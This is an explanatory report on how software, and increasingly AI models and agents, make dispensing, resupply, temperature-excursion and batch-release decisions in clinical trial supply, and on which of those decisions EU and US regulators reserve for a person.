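# Human oversight of automated dispensing and shipment decisions in clinical trial supply

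## What does software decide in a clinical trial's supply chain?

A clinical trial tests a drug by giving it to some patients and giving others a placebo or an established treatment for comparison. The sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial and is responsible for it, must supply all of these to the sites, the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients. Regulators use the term investigational product for the drug under test and for the placebo or comparison treatment. Sites receive these products in numbered packs called kits. Most large trials assign treatments by chance (randomisation), and many keep patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment (blinding), so that expectations do not influence the results.

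Someone therefore has to track which numbered pack holds which treatment, keep every site in stock, and pick the right pack when a patient arrives. Sponsors leave most of this to interactive response technology (IRT), central software that randomises patients, assigns kits and orders supplies. Vendors also sell it under the name randomisation and trial supply management. Site staff use it through a web page or, in older systems, by telephone. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on the use of interactive response technologies* (2013), developers first built these systems to keep drug available at sites. They later added functions for dose changes, expiry dates and emergency unblinding, which reveals one patient's treatment when their care requires it.

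A wrong decision in this chain can leave a patient with the wrong drug, the wrong dose, an expired or degraded drug, or no drug. It can also reveal which treatment each patient is taking, which may spoil the trial even if no patient is harmed.

### From the packaging line to the site

Trial kits are first packed on a line that may be handling active drug and placebo at the same time. The European Commission warns in its *Detailed Commission guidelines on good manufacturing practice for investigational medicinal products* (2017) that packaging errors are more likely than with marketed medicines, and harder to detect, particularly when blinded products look alike. At this stage, people decide whether a batch can be released. In the EU, a named expert called a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch before release, using manufacturing records, test results and the finished packs.

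The sponsor's staff or the vendor then load a list into the IRT that gives the contents, batch and expiry date for each kit number. This list is part of the reference data, the lists and tables the software relies on. The IRT cannot check the tablets themselves, so if the list shows a placebo pack as active drug, the pack will go to a patient who should have received the drug.

Certified kits wait in a depot, and the software decides when to send them on. Oracle's documentation for its trial platform shows the mechanism in some detail. A supply manager chooses the weekdays and the hour at which the system compares each site's stock with its needs, according to Oracle's *Supply settings fields*. The comparison can follow either of two rules, which Oracle's *Which resupply strategy should I use?* sets out. Under the minimum/maximum rule, a site whose stock has run low receives enough kits to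 bring it back to a fixed ceiling. The predictive rule looks at the patients already enrolled and their planned visits:

- Projected need = kits for visits in the "trigger weeks" + minimum buffer
- Total quantity needed = kits for visits in the "resupply weeks" + maximum buffer

Under Oracle's definition, the system places an order when a site's available stock is at or below its projected need. Oracle's *Create a predictive resupply strategy* gives an example with two trigger weeks and four resupply weeks. Suppose a site's patients need 6 kits over the next two weeks, with a buffer of 2, and 11 kits over the next four weeks, with a buffer of 5. The projected need is 8 kits, so the site gets a shipment on that run if it has 8 kits but not if it has 9. The shipment is sized against a total of 16 kits, the four-week need plus its buffer.

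Oracle's *Define dynamic resupply strategies* describes a newer option that adjusts to the number of active patients at a site without anyone changing the settings. It doesn't count patients whose dosing is on hold or who skipped their last dispensing visit. This saves drug but could cause a shortage. If a patient misses one visit and attends the next, the calculation will have set aside no drug for them, and only the buffer stock can cover that visit.

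The software also has to hold back kits close to expiry. The European Medicines Agency expects an IRT to contain cut-off dates for shipping and dispensing that allow for the length of treatment and for slow routes to distant countries. The agency's concern came partly from inspections that found expired medication had reached patients.

The contents of a shipment can break the blind. If one patient is due for treatment and one kit arrives, staff may link the two, so sponsors of blinded trials typically forbid single-kit shipments and have the system add another kit. Oracle also cautions that dispensing kits in numerical order can let staff work out that two patients are on the same treatment, and its default setting scrambles the numbers.

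Automatic ordering is common but not universal. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, describe a Beijing hospital whose pharmacies handle more than 200 active drug trials. Sponsors there generally provide no IRT for non-randomised trials, and pharmacy staff typically place orders outside an IRT through the sponsor's monitors. Five of the hospital's staff listed 44 ways the site's own handling could fail, from receipt to return. They scored each from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. Running short of drug in an open-label trial, where everyone knows the treatment, tied for the highest product, 45 out of a possible 125. These scores reflect the judgement of five people at one hospital rather than a count of actual errors.

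### Transit, receipt and quarantine

Temperature-sensitive kits travel with a logger, a small device that records the temperature on the way. At the site, a pharmacist checks the contents against the packing slip, looks for damage, reads the logger and acknowledges the delivery in the IRT. If the logger shows a temperature excursion, a period outside the product's labelled range, the kits go into quarantine and no one can dispense them until a person or system clears them. A person can quarantine the whole shipment by hand, as Oracle's *Quarantine a shipment with temperature excursions* describes. Suvoda, another IRT vendor, advertises software that changes the kits' status itself after staff upload the logger's data.

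A setting in Oracle's software lets the sponsor choose whether to quarantine kits that arrive without a temperature logger or receive them as normal. Receiving them as normal admits drug with no temperature record into usable stock. The Beijing team gave failure to notice a missing logger the highest score for severity but the lowest for both likelihood and difficulty of detection. They rated it a greater risk (32 points) that a pharmacist would see a damaged or overheated delivery and not enter it in the IRT, since the software may then keep treating those kits as fit for use.

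The next decision is the shipment disposition, which is whether to release, hold or reject the delivery. *Interactive Response Technologies for IP Temperature Excursions* (2014), a Pharmaceutical Technology interview with an IRT supplier's client services director, describes two ways to make it. In the manual method, the sponsor compares the temperature logger's data with what is known about the drug's stability, then releases the kits or permanently blocks them. In the automatic method, the IRT stores the permitted limits, a user enters how far and for how long the temperature strayed, and the software returns a decision immediately. Clinical Trials Arena describes a later refinement in which a separate temperature system sends the result to the IRT, again under rules the sponsor has specified. A decision that is too lenient can put degraded drug on the shelf, while one that is too strict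 or too slow can leave patients without treatment.

### From the shelf to the patient

Site staff register each patient visit in the IRT. At the first treatment visit, the software draws a treatment from the randomisation list, sometimes using separate lists for different groups of patients, such as those at different disease stages. It then looks in the site's stock for a kit with matching contents that is in date and not quarantined. Where the dose depends on weight or body surface area, the IRT works it out from the figure staff entered and a look-up table. In its *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), the European Medicines Agency tells sponsors to check these tables against the protocol, the trial's governing plan, and to test values on the borderline between two doses. These tests don't catch a mistyped weight, which can lead to a wrong dose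 even when the software works correctly.

The IRT assigns a kit, which staff then dispense and the patient may or may not take. In *Getting IRT Right*, Mooney (2023) rightly objects when people in the field say, as they often do, that the IRT "dispenses" the drug. The assignment records only what is intended. Unless someone enters a confirmation, the IRT contains no evidence that staff dispensed the kit or that the patient took the drug.

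Under the good clinical practice (GCP) guideline of ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulators' technical requirements, the investigator (the doctor in charge at the site) and the institution remain responsible for dispensing even when the sponsor supplies the software. At the Beijing hospital, the investigator writes a prescription, a research coordinator takes it to the pharmacy with the randomisation form, and a pharmacist checks it and hands over the kit. Six of the ten highest risk scores in Zhang and colleagues' paper are in this dispensing phase. A prescription that does not match the randomisation form scored 45. Handing over the wrong drug scored 40, as did dispensing from the prescription alone when the IRT had assigned a specific kit.

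Patients later return leftover drug and empty packs, and staff count them to estimate how much each patient took. Nobody should destroy unused product until the sponsor has authorised it in writing and staff have reconciled what the site received, used and got back. A mismatch may show that a patient received the wrong kit, but by then the patient has usually taken the drug. Some trials also let a site give a patient's reusable kits back to that patient, and a miscount can then leave the patient without enough drug to last until the next visit.

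### What blinding hides from the site

A pharmacist can read a marketed medicine's name and strength on the box, but packs in a blinded trial look the same by design, and staff tell them apart by number. The European Commission has manufacturers label blinded products with the expiry date of whichever expires soonest, so the date does not reveal the contents either. Site staff can confirm that the number on the pack matches the number on the assignment form, that the date has not passed and that the seal is intact, but not that the pack contains what the patient should receive. If the kit list is wrong, the form and the pack still match, so even a careful check will not catch the error.

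Asking a colleague at the sponsor may not help. ICH says that sponsor staff and contractors who deal with site staff should not have unblinding information either, unless the trial's design justifies it. Some trials appoint an unblinded pharmacist or monitor who can check the treatment assignment, but each of these people adds a way for it to leak. The Beijing list, for example, includes an unblinded pharmacist handing drug directly to a blinded coordinator. The investigator can break the code in an emergency, but that compromises the blind for that patient, and an IRT will disclose the wrong treatment if its records are wrong.

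### Where people stand in relation to the decision

In the most cautious arrangement, human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. Batch certification works this way, and so does manual review of an excursion, since the affected kits stay blocked until someone has looked at the data.

Resupply is usually supervised less closely. The software creates the shipment, and a supply manager who follows the stock reports can change a site's settings or order a shipment manually. This takes far less labour than approving every shipment, but the manager may not notice a bad order until the shipment has left the depot.

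The software assigns a kit while the patient is in the clinic, and nobody at the sponsor reviews the choice. Confidence in that choice therefore has to come from validation, which is documented testing, done before the trial opens, that the system does what its specification says. The European Medicines Agency expects the sponsor or another responsible party to sign off the system before first use and, where possible, tests to be run by someone other than the person who wrote them. People exercise judgement when they write the rules and the test cases. The pharmacist still handles each kit, but in a blinded trial can check little beyond its number.

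One IRT normally contains all of these arrangements, and a sponsor can move a decision from one to another by changing a setting. The clearest case is excursions, where switching on automatic verdicts means that quality staff set the limits instead of judging each delivery. IQVIA, a large trial contractor and IRT vendor, expects the sponsor's quality group to help set those limits for each medication and to review them during the trial (*Supply Chain Logistics Experts Share Best Practices*, 2024).

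### Rules, trained models and agents

Everything described so far can run on rule-based software, which follows rules written by people. With the resupply formula, for example, anyone who has the inputs can redo the sum and see why a box was or was not due. A trained model, such as software that recognises a kit in a photograph, learns its behaviour from data, so there is no written rule to read. Language-model agents are trained models built on systems that produce text, and they can also plan and carry out a series of tasks using other software.

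Most of the evidence on how widely the newer kinds of software are used comes from companies that sell them. Medidata's *How is AI Being Used in Clinical Trials?* (2026) gives results from a survey of senior clinical operations leaders that the vendor ran with the research firm Everest Group. A third of organisations were using AI in at least a handful of their trials, and the rest were exploring or piloting it. The survey covers trial operations in general, so the share using AI for drug supply could be much lower.

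Some kit handling uses trained models. IQVIA's product page *IRT Drug Supply* advertises a mobile app that identifies kits by image recognition and counts returned tablets by machine learning. IQVIA's *Transforming Clinical Supply Chains* (2026) claims that the company's resupply engine continuously adjusts shipments to enrolment and site performance without depending on predefined rules. IQVIA does not name the method, so the engine may be a trained model or conventional optimisation. Full automation does not require AI. *From Production to Clinical Site*, by the logger manufacturer ELPRO, announces a future product that will release or quarantine each kit with no manual step, using fixed rules about how much temperature exposure the drug can tolerate.

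Agents are used at an earlier stage, to build the IRT for a particular trial. In *Agentic AI in RTSM Redefines How Clinical Trial Teams Spend Their Time*, Geismar (2026), a senior vice president of Suvoda, writes that agents turn the approved protocol into a configuration, draft the specification and produce the test scripts. Experts write the agents' instructions and sign off the results, and the agents may not alter the validated core code. In Suvoda's preliminary testing, the agents cut the time from kickoff to the sponsor's acceptance testing by up to 80 per cent in some cases. Agents can also update a running trial's set-up, for instance when its protocol changes, and experts again review and validate the result. For day-to-day work in live trials, Geismar describes assistants that help staff look up information such as depot stock and enrolment.

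None of these companies describes a trained model or an agent that picks a patient's treatment, sets a dose or clears an overheated delivery. But the agents' work affects those decisions indirectly. Automatic assignment is only as safe as the testing that preceded it, and if agents draft both the configuration and its tests, the same misreading of the protocol can appear in both. The tests would then pass, and the people signing off, or test scripts the sponsor had written independently, would have to catch the error.

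## Which decisions do regulators reserve for a person, and why?

Regulators in the EU and the United States require a person's decision at only a few points. Someone has to approve each batch before patients receive it, and in the EU that has to be a Qualified Person. European guidance also calls for a person's decision at a few other points, most clearly when a kit's expiry date changes. Software makes far more decisions when it orders stock and picks kits for patients. These rules don't require anyone to approve each of those decisions, but they do require the sponsor to validate the software.

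The rules differ in legal force. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (No 536/2014) is binding law. It has applied since January 2022 and has covered all ongoing drug trials in the EU since January 2025. The American counterpart is title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Guidelines rank below both. They set out how a regulator expects companies to comply, usually with the word "should", and a company may work differently if it can convince inspectors that its own method gives at least as much control. The reflection paper on IRTs ranks lower still. In the paper's conclusion, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) states that it is not guidance in the sense used in European or national law.

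Ignoring guidance can still harm a sponsor's application to market a drug. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) warns that inspectors who find inadequate validation records may recommend excluding the affected data from the application. Sponsors also may not use a vendor that refuses to let inspectors see its documentation, no matter how many other sponsors use the same system.

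### Certifying and releasing a batch

Article 62 of the Clinical Trials Regulation makes the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring and certifying that every batch of investigational product made in or imported into the EU meets good manufacturing practice. Software may assemble the batch record, compare test results with their limits and flag gaps, but it cannot issue the certificate.

Before a batch can go to patients, EU rules provide for a two-step release, which *How to handle Expiry Dates under the CTR* lists among the matters at the interface between GMP and GCP. The QP first checks that the manufacturer made, packed and tested the batch properly, and certifies it. The sponsor then decides whether the trial may use it now, which depends partly on whether the authorities have approved the trial, and releases it. Either step can delay supply, for example if a country has not yet approved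 the trial or the QP finds a problem in the packaging record.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives guidance on certification by a Qualified Person (QP), and its principles extend to investigational products. It reserves three rather formal checks for the QP personally: that the manufacturer's authorisation permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records the result. There are twenty-one further tasks, such as making sure that the starting materials comply, according to *Finally published*, a trade summary of the annex. The QP may delegate these tasks and rely on the company's quality systems, but should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The certificate thus expresses one person's judgement, which may be based largely on other people's work and the output of validated systems.

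The EU overhauled its pharmaceutical legislation in 2026, according to EMA's *New EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025). The new acts replace Directive 2001/83/EC, according to *EU Pharma Package*. The Commission's GMP annexes cite that directive as their legal basis, but replacing it does not by itself end QP certification of trial batches, because the Clinical Trials Regulation requires it.

### What Annex 11 expects of the computer system

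Many manufacturers record certification electronically. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's GMP guidelines on computerised systems, the system should allow only QPs to certify a batch, identify and record who certified it, and use an electronic signature for the certification. It should also be able to print the batch's records with an indication of whether any data has changed since the original entry, which would let a QP ask why someone altered a test result, for example.

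The European Commission is more permissive about other work. Under the annex, a company may replace a manual operation with software if doing so does not reduce product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. The annex does not explain how to assess the risk of the manual process, although a company needs that assessment to show that the risk has not increased.

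Under the annex, critical data entered by hand should have an additional check. This may be done by "a second operator or by validated electronic means", so a second person is not required. The annex covers GMP activities, but EMA extends it to trial supply software in its reflection paper, where it expects sponsors to validate an IRT in line with the annex.

The 2011 text is being revised and remains current until the revision is finished. EMA's inspectors drafted the revision with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international body of GMP inspectorates (European Commission, *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). The draft appeared in July 2025. By April 2026, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working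 Group* (2026) sets a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The revision was still in progress on 25 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*.

The draft, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, omits both the clause that limits certification to QPs and the second check on typed data. Dropping the QP clause would change little, since the law reserves certification for QPs anyway. Dropping the second check matters more. In its place, the system would test whether an entry is plausible, for instance whether it falls within an expected range, and alert the user if it is not. If a kit's new expiry date is 30 September 2027 and someone types 30 November 2027, the system would raise no alert because both dates are plausible, but a second person comparing the entry with the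 certificate would have a good chance of noticing the error. The draft also gives preference to validated links between systems over retyping. These links would prevent such typing errors, but they would still copy a date that was wrong at its source.

Under the draft, staff who did not do the work themselves should also review the audit trail, the automatic log of who changed what and when, normally before the batch is released. The QP should have access to reviews that bear directly on the release. Only users with the right privileges should acknowledge a critical alarm, and they should add a comment giving their reason. If the final text keeps these provisions, manufacturers' staff would spend less effort checking keystrokes and more examining changes and alarms.

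### Changing an expiry date

A new drug often enters trials with a short shelf life, because the manufacturer is still collecting data on how well it keeps. As results come in, the expiry date moves later, but kits already at sites still show the old one. Relabelling them is laborious and causes errors. Sponsors therefore asked regulators to let them leave the date off the label and rely on the IRT to track it. Regulators were wary, because inspectors had reported both problems with IRT validation and cases of expired drug reaching patients. The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper does not report how many patients received expired drug, or whether any came to harm.

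Most of the paper's human checks concern how a new expiry date reaches the software. A QP first extends the date after a review of the stability data. The authorities must also have approved the extension, either as a change to the trial's authorisation or as part of a plan they accepted earlier. The new date goes onto a revised certificate, and the sponsor passes it to the right person at the IRT provider. An ordinary email is generally not enough. Inspectors had seen clinical project managers announce new dates by email, and EMA expects someone involved in manufacturing, such as the QP, to take part.

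Someone at the provider then enters the date, and a second person verifies that it is correct and has reached the live system that sites use. The verifier documents the result, and the provider tells the sponsor that the update is complete. EMA asks for the same second-person check when someone changes the data for a single kit. Unlike Annex 11, the paper does not offer validated electronic means as a substitute for the second person, although the verifier may record the check electronically.

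If the label carried no expiry date, EMA also wanted a check at the site. Trial staff had to administer the drug, and patients could take none home. For each kit, the IRT had to produce an assignment report showing the patient, the kit number and the expiry date. The investigator, or whoever gave the drug on the investigator's behalf, had to check this report and file a record of the check. EMA also required the site to have access to a certificate, signed by the QP, that showed the expiry date. Comparing the report with the certificate could reveal a wrong date in the IRT. Checking the report alone is a weak safeguard against that error, because the report takes its date from the same database.

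The ban on undated kits for home use drew objections. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2014), GlaxoSmithKline noted that the draft's only reason for the ban was that patients might fail to return kits and take the drug after it had expired. The company thought sponsors could prevent this by tracking returned kits, and noted that the United States was less restrictive. The agency replied only that the paper presented "the current consensus". A stronger argument for the ban is that patients at home have no access to the IRT, so a printed date is the only check that still works after a missed return visit.

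Much of this no longer applies directly. In a disclaimer dated 30 March 2023, the European Medicines Agency says the paper reflects its thinking in 2013 and covers trials authorised under the old Clinical Trials Directive. The agency has not revised it for the Clinical Trials Regulation, which lets sponsors omit the expiry date only from the inner packaging and in specific cases. Trials under the directive had to end or move to the regulation by January 2025, so the site's check of the assignment report has lost most of its original purpose. The advice on how to update an expiry date remains useful because a wrong date in an IRT can still stop a usable kit from reaching a patient or let an expired one through.

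### Good clinical practice and the investigator

ICH completed the current version of its GCP guideline, E6(R3), in January 2025. The EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to take appropriate account of ICH's guidelines, while the US Food and Drug Administration publishes them as non-binding guidance.

Under E6(R3), the sponsor supplies the investigational product and determines the acceptable storage conditions. The investigator and the institution are responsible for dispensing it. They may assign the work to a pharmacist but must still oversee it. Likewise, a sponsor that hires an IRT vendor keeps overall responsibility for the vendor's work. The guideline does not require the sponsor, investigator or institution to approve each output of the software.

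The guideline relies on validation for computerised systems. EMA's 2026 notice quotes the guideline's principles that systems should be "fit for purpose" and that sponsors should implement them in proportion to the risks to participants and the importance of the data. The sponsor must also keep an audit trail, restrict access and protect the blind. The notice is mainly about whether regulators can trust a trial's data. It strongly supports requiring documented validation for an IRT but has little bearing on who should look at a kit before a patient uses it.

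The European Medicines Agency's 2023 guideline on computerised systems gives people a role in checking some of the clinical data, such as a patient's disease stage, that sites enter into interactive response technology (IRT). The agency expects important data of this kind to be verified against the patient's source records or reconciled with the trial's main database. Where the IRT feeds that database, the investigator should control the data the site has entered and authorise changes to them.

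### The American regulations

US law requires a human decision on each batch but does not assign it to an individual expert. Under 21 CFR 211.22, a manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject drug products and to review production records for errors. The regulations define the unit as any person or organisational element the firm designates for the task. Most products made for phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, are exempt from part 211, but the general statutory duty to follow good manufacturing practice still applies.

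Section 211.68 allows companies to use computers in making, packing and holding drugs, provided they check the equipment under a written programme. They must also check the accuracy of the system's inputs and outputs, and how much they check depends on the system's complexity and reliability. For some operations, such as weighing out ingredients, the regulations normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Automated equipment can do the work instead if one person checks that it did so properly.

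The labelling rules also allow suitable equipment to do a check that they do not allow one person to do alone. When staff apply cut labels by hand, one permitted safeguard is for electronic equipment to examine every pack. If the company relies on visual inspection instead, one person must examine every pack and a second must independently verify the result.

Under part 312, which governs the trial itself, the investigator is responsible for controlling the drug and may give it only to patients under the investigator's own supervision or that of a subordinate investigator. The investigator must also keep records of dates, quantities and use by patients. Buying an IRT does not relieve the investigator of these personal duties. But part 312 does not require the investigator to choose the kit or countersign the software's choice.

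### Why people stand at these points

Regulators seldom explain why a decision needs a person, so the reasons have to be inferred partly from the pattern of the rules. The most obvious reason is that a person can be held accountable. Inspectors can ask a QP why a batch passed, and EU medicines law lets member states suspend a QP who faces proceedings for failing in these duties. No comparable sanction works on a program. A company as a whole could answer for its software, which is closer to the American approach, but then each employee may assume that someone else checked.

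Harm to the patient may also be irreversible, since nobody can take back a dose. Regulators still place the human check with the QP, weeks or months before the dose, rather than at kit assignment, the last step before the patient receives the drug. They do this largely because blinding keeps site staff and patients from seeing that a pack's contents are wrong. The QP can still compare the product with its manufacturing records, so the earlier check does more good.

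Scale also matters, because one wrong expiry date for a batch can affect every site that holds its kits, while a mistyped body weight affects one patient. But scale cannot explain why the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wants a second person to verify a change to a single kit. A better explanation is that validation tests the software before the trial opens and cannot cover what people type into it later. Annex 11's additional check and the American checks on input both address this limitation. EMA also describes a wrong dose assignment, which a typing error can cause, as a significant risk to safety.

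Human approval would make some decisions worse, such as randomisation, which works because nobody chooses the treatment. A doctor who could approve or refuse each assignment might steer sicker patients towards one arm of the trial. EMA therefore asks for a process that the sponsor controls and can reconstruct afterwards. Resupply does not carry this risk, and a supply manager can often correct a badly sized order before a patient misses a dose, so regulators can leave the level of supervision to the sponsor.

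Temperature excursions fit this pattern poorly. There are good reasons to involve a person, because a spoiled drug may look normal and a wrong decision can affect a whole delivery. But neither Annex 11 nor the reflection paper nor part 312 names anyone who must clear a delivery that became too warm, so sponsors have been able to automate the decision.

### Does a signature make patients safer?

Someone who accepts these reasons could still object that a signature only helps inspectors assign blame after an error. The findings on expired drug give this objection some support, since some patients received expired kits even though the old directive already required QPs to certify trial batches. Certifying that a batch was sound on a certain day cannot stop a site from dispensing an expired kit eight months later if the IRT holds the wrong expiry date or fails to enforce the right one.

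As part of its response, EMA asked for another signed declaration. If an IRT controls expiry dates, a QP should declare that the system has been assessed against GMP and GCP with satisfactory results. According to EMA's record of the comments, GlaxoSmithKline described the draft form as "added bureaucracy with unclear value". AstraZeneca objected that GCP compliance is the sponsor's responsibility and proposed separate declarations for the QP and the sponsor. The final form still has the QP vouch for both GMP and GCP compliance. A QP can sign it without having audited the provider, but must briefly justify this and explain how they know the provider meets the standards. AstraZeneca's objection was reasonable, because a person who signs for matters outside their own field is accountable for something they may be unable to judge.

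An electronic signature can prove that a QP signed a record and when, but not that the QP read it. According to Part 11 Solutions' copy of the draft revision of Annex 11, signers would have to log in again in full before signing, but would need only a password or a biometric check for signatures that immediately follow. These checks protect against impersonation but don't stop a QP from signing too hastily.

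Careful reading may also not be enough. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose quality team approved an AI tool's risk ratings one at a time. Each looked reasonable, and only a comparison of several months of results revealed that the tool had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk, including some that deserved a high rating. This is a single manufacturing case from a consultant's practice, but the problem does not depend on AI, since a reviewer who sees one result at a time cannot see a pattern.

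The objection is much weaker when the reviewer has something definite to compare and the power to stop the process. The second person who verifies an expiry update can compare the QP's certificate with the live record, and if the dates differ, one of them is wrong. A QP can keep a batch out of the trial by refusing to certify it. Having to answer for the outcome may also lead signers to demand better evidence, though the regulations and guidelines give no figures on how often that happens. The case for the QP's declaration on an IRT as a safety measure is weaker, because the signer does not check any kit or date against a record and may be relying on someone else's audit.

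## What do regulators add when the software is an AI model?

Regulators have so far added few binding rules for AI in clinical trial supply. The EU's draft Annex 22 to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines covers trained models that help to make and pack medicines, but it would not cover a model that chooses a patient's kit. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied its existing manufacturing rules to a company that had let AI agents write its production documents, and told the company to have a person clear everything such agents produce. The EU draft is less strict about reviewing each output if the company has tested the model thoroughly. A company that tests less and relies on reviewers instead would have to monitor how well they review.

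### Which models the draft covers

The draft *Annex 22* would supplement Annex 11 for systems that contain a trained model. EMA's inspectors wrote the six-page draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), and the European Commission released it for consultation in July 2025 alongside the revision of Annex 11. It would apply to "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example on a trial's packaging line would be a camera system trained to accept or reject printed kit labels. Software that follows fixed rules would remain under Annex 11 alone.

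The draft accepts only static and deterministic models for critical uses. A static model does not keep learning once it is in service. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so the label camera would give the same result each time it processed the same photograph. Adaptive models, which keep learning, and probabilistic models, which may give different outputs for the same input, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from these applications.

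The draft gives no reason for this, but one follows from how validation works. In the trade commentary *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) calls the validated state a claim about continuity. Test results remain meaningful only while the system in use is close enough to the one the company tested. A static, deterministic model can still be inaccurate. A camera that misses a smudged digit will miss the same smudge every time, but the company can reproduce the error and measure how often it occurs.

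Language models may still do non-critical work, as long as qualified staff are always responsible for making sure the output is suitable. A person must therefore answer for a language model's summary of a training manual, even though a well-tested camera may pass or reject kit labels without anyone approving each decision. The drafters evidently trust testing more than human review, at least for models that a company can test properly.

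The draft is harder to apply to agents. As Drapeau points out, it never uses the word, although an agent built on a language model is generative and therefore excluded from critical uses. Suvoda describes agents that draft the configuration of an IRT, which people review and test before it affects any patient. A mistake in the configuration could still give many patients the wrong kit. The draft doesn't define "direct impact", so a company could argue either way about whether this use is critical.

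### Matching the process that the model replaces

Under clause 4.3, a model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. An expert in that process sets the pass mark, and the company approves it before testing starts. This implies the company knows how well its people do the job today. Drapeau doubts that many companies do, because most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

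Measuring it can take a lot of work. Suppose inspectors on the packaging line miss 3 in every 100 faulty labels. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses fewer, the company would need to test it on about 100 faulty labels and have it catch them all. If the camera missed one, the company would need nearly 160 in total. Faulty labels are rare on a good line, so the company would have to collect them for a long time or print them on purpose. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test data unless the company can fully justify it.

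The numbers grow further because the draft requires enough test cases for each relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of defect. Sachin Bhandari's case in Pharmaceutical Online, of the AI tool that underrated one site's incidents, shows why subgroups need their own tests. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low scores to incidents from a packaging site because they lacked words such as "sterile". A separate test on the packaging site's incidents would probably have exposed the fault before anyone relied on the ratings. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

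Clause 4.3 is less clear about models that are better in one respect and worse in another. The camera might catch more faulty labels than people do but also reject more good ones, which matters if the drug is scarce and a trial has few spare kits. The draft suggests measuring both kinds of error and leaves the expert to decide what is acceptable.

### When the model is unsure

Many trained models attach a confidence score to each answer. Under the draft, the company should log these scores during testing and set a threshold below which the model should not make predictions. If the score is very low, clause 9.2 says the company should consider letting the model return "undecided" instead of a doubtful answer. In practice, a person would then have to look at the label. Raising the threshold sends more labels to reviewers, so this setting largely determines their workload, but the draft does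 not propose a value.

This safeguard catches errors only when the model's confidence is low. A camera system may report high confidence in its result for a label layout that is new to it, and that label would go through without review. To address this, the draft would have the company monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data used to test the model. Drapeau argues that the problem is worse for language models, because the probability a model assigns to its next word does not measure whether the resulting statement is true.

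People also review the model before it goes into service. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, for instance as a heat map over the photograph. Someone then reviews these features as part of approving the test results. If the heat map shows that the model relied on the edge of the conveyor belt and not the printed number, a good test score is weak evidence that it can read the number. This review is likely to be more careful than one on a running line, since nobody is waiting for a kit.

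### Less testing in exchange for review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a model only advises a human operator and the company has therefore tested it less. The company must describe the operator's responsibility in the document that defines the model's intended use. It should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", and keep records of the reviews. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model was tested.

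Bhandari reads the two clauses as a trade in which the company may test the model less but must document and monitor the reviewer's part in the process. He considers monitoring the reviewer the harder part, since teams are used to testing software but few have much experience of proving that someone's reviews are consistent.

The trade makes sense only if reviewers catch the errors that fuller testing would have found. The draft sets no minimum for how many they should catch and doesn't require testing the model and reviewer together. A company could therefore count completed reviews and call the performance consistent, even if its reviewers were approving everything. As a better test, Drapeau suggests giving reviewers material with known faults, such as an altered fact or an invented reference, to see whether they notice under realistic time pressure. He would also qualify each reviewer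 for one system, version and task, so a major vendor update would mean reassessing the reviewer.

A company that properly measured its inspectors' performance for clause 4.3 would already have much of what it needs here. It can use the same set of faulty labels to test how well inspectors perform alone and with the camera's advice. They might perform worse with the advice.

### Industry's case for judging by risk

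The draft drew about 1,300 public comments, according to EMA's (2026) notes from a February meeting with trade associations. The associations wanted more flexibility, including the option to use generative AI in critical work if a robust risk-based framework supports it.

Their argument has some merit, because a rule that sorts models by type can misjudge how dangerous they are. A deterministic model that releases bad kits does more harm than a language model whose suggestions someone checks against a certificate. Drug makers also already control sources of variation. Drapeau's examples are potency tests that use living cells, whose results differ from run to run, and staff, who sometimes reach different conclusions from the same information. Regulators expect companies to train and monitor staff and to make someone accountable for the decision, without requiring people to be deterministic.

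But language models have more serious problems than varying output, as Drapeau himself acknowledges. A company that buys one cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data, so a good result may reflect memorization. The model's explanation of its answer is more output and may not correspond to how it reached the answer. The vendor may also change a hosted model without the customer noticing. All of these problems would remain if engineers removed most of the randomness, which they can do by having the model always choose the likeliest next word. Industry is probably right that "probabilistic" is the wrong dividing line, but choosing a different one would not supply the missing evidence.

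EMA is willing to reconsider its focus on whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in a May 2026 interview that the drafting group would decide whether to look instead at the model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and at how a company can reduce the risks (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026, in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

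The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to collect expert opinion, mainly on guardrails, which are controls meant to prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. The workshop's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions. EMA asked how much human review a company still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for any combination of guardrails and oversight. It also asked what evidence, such as stress tests and failure analyses, would justify relying on a guardrail.

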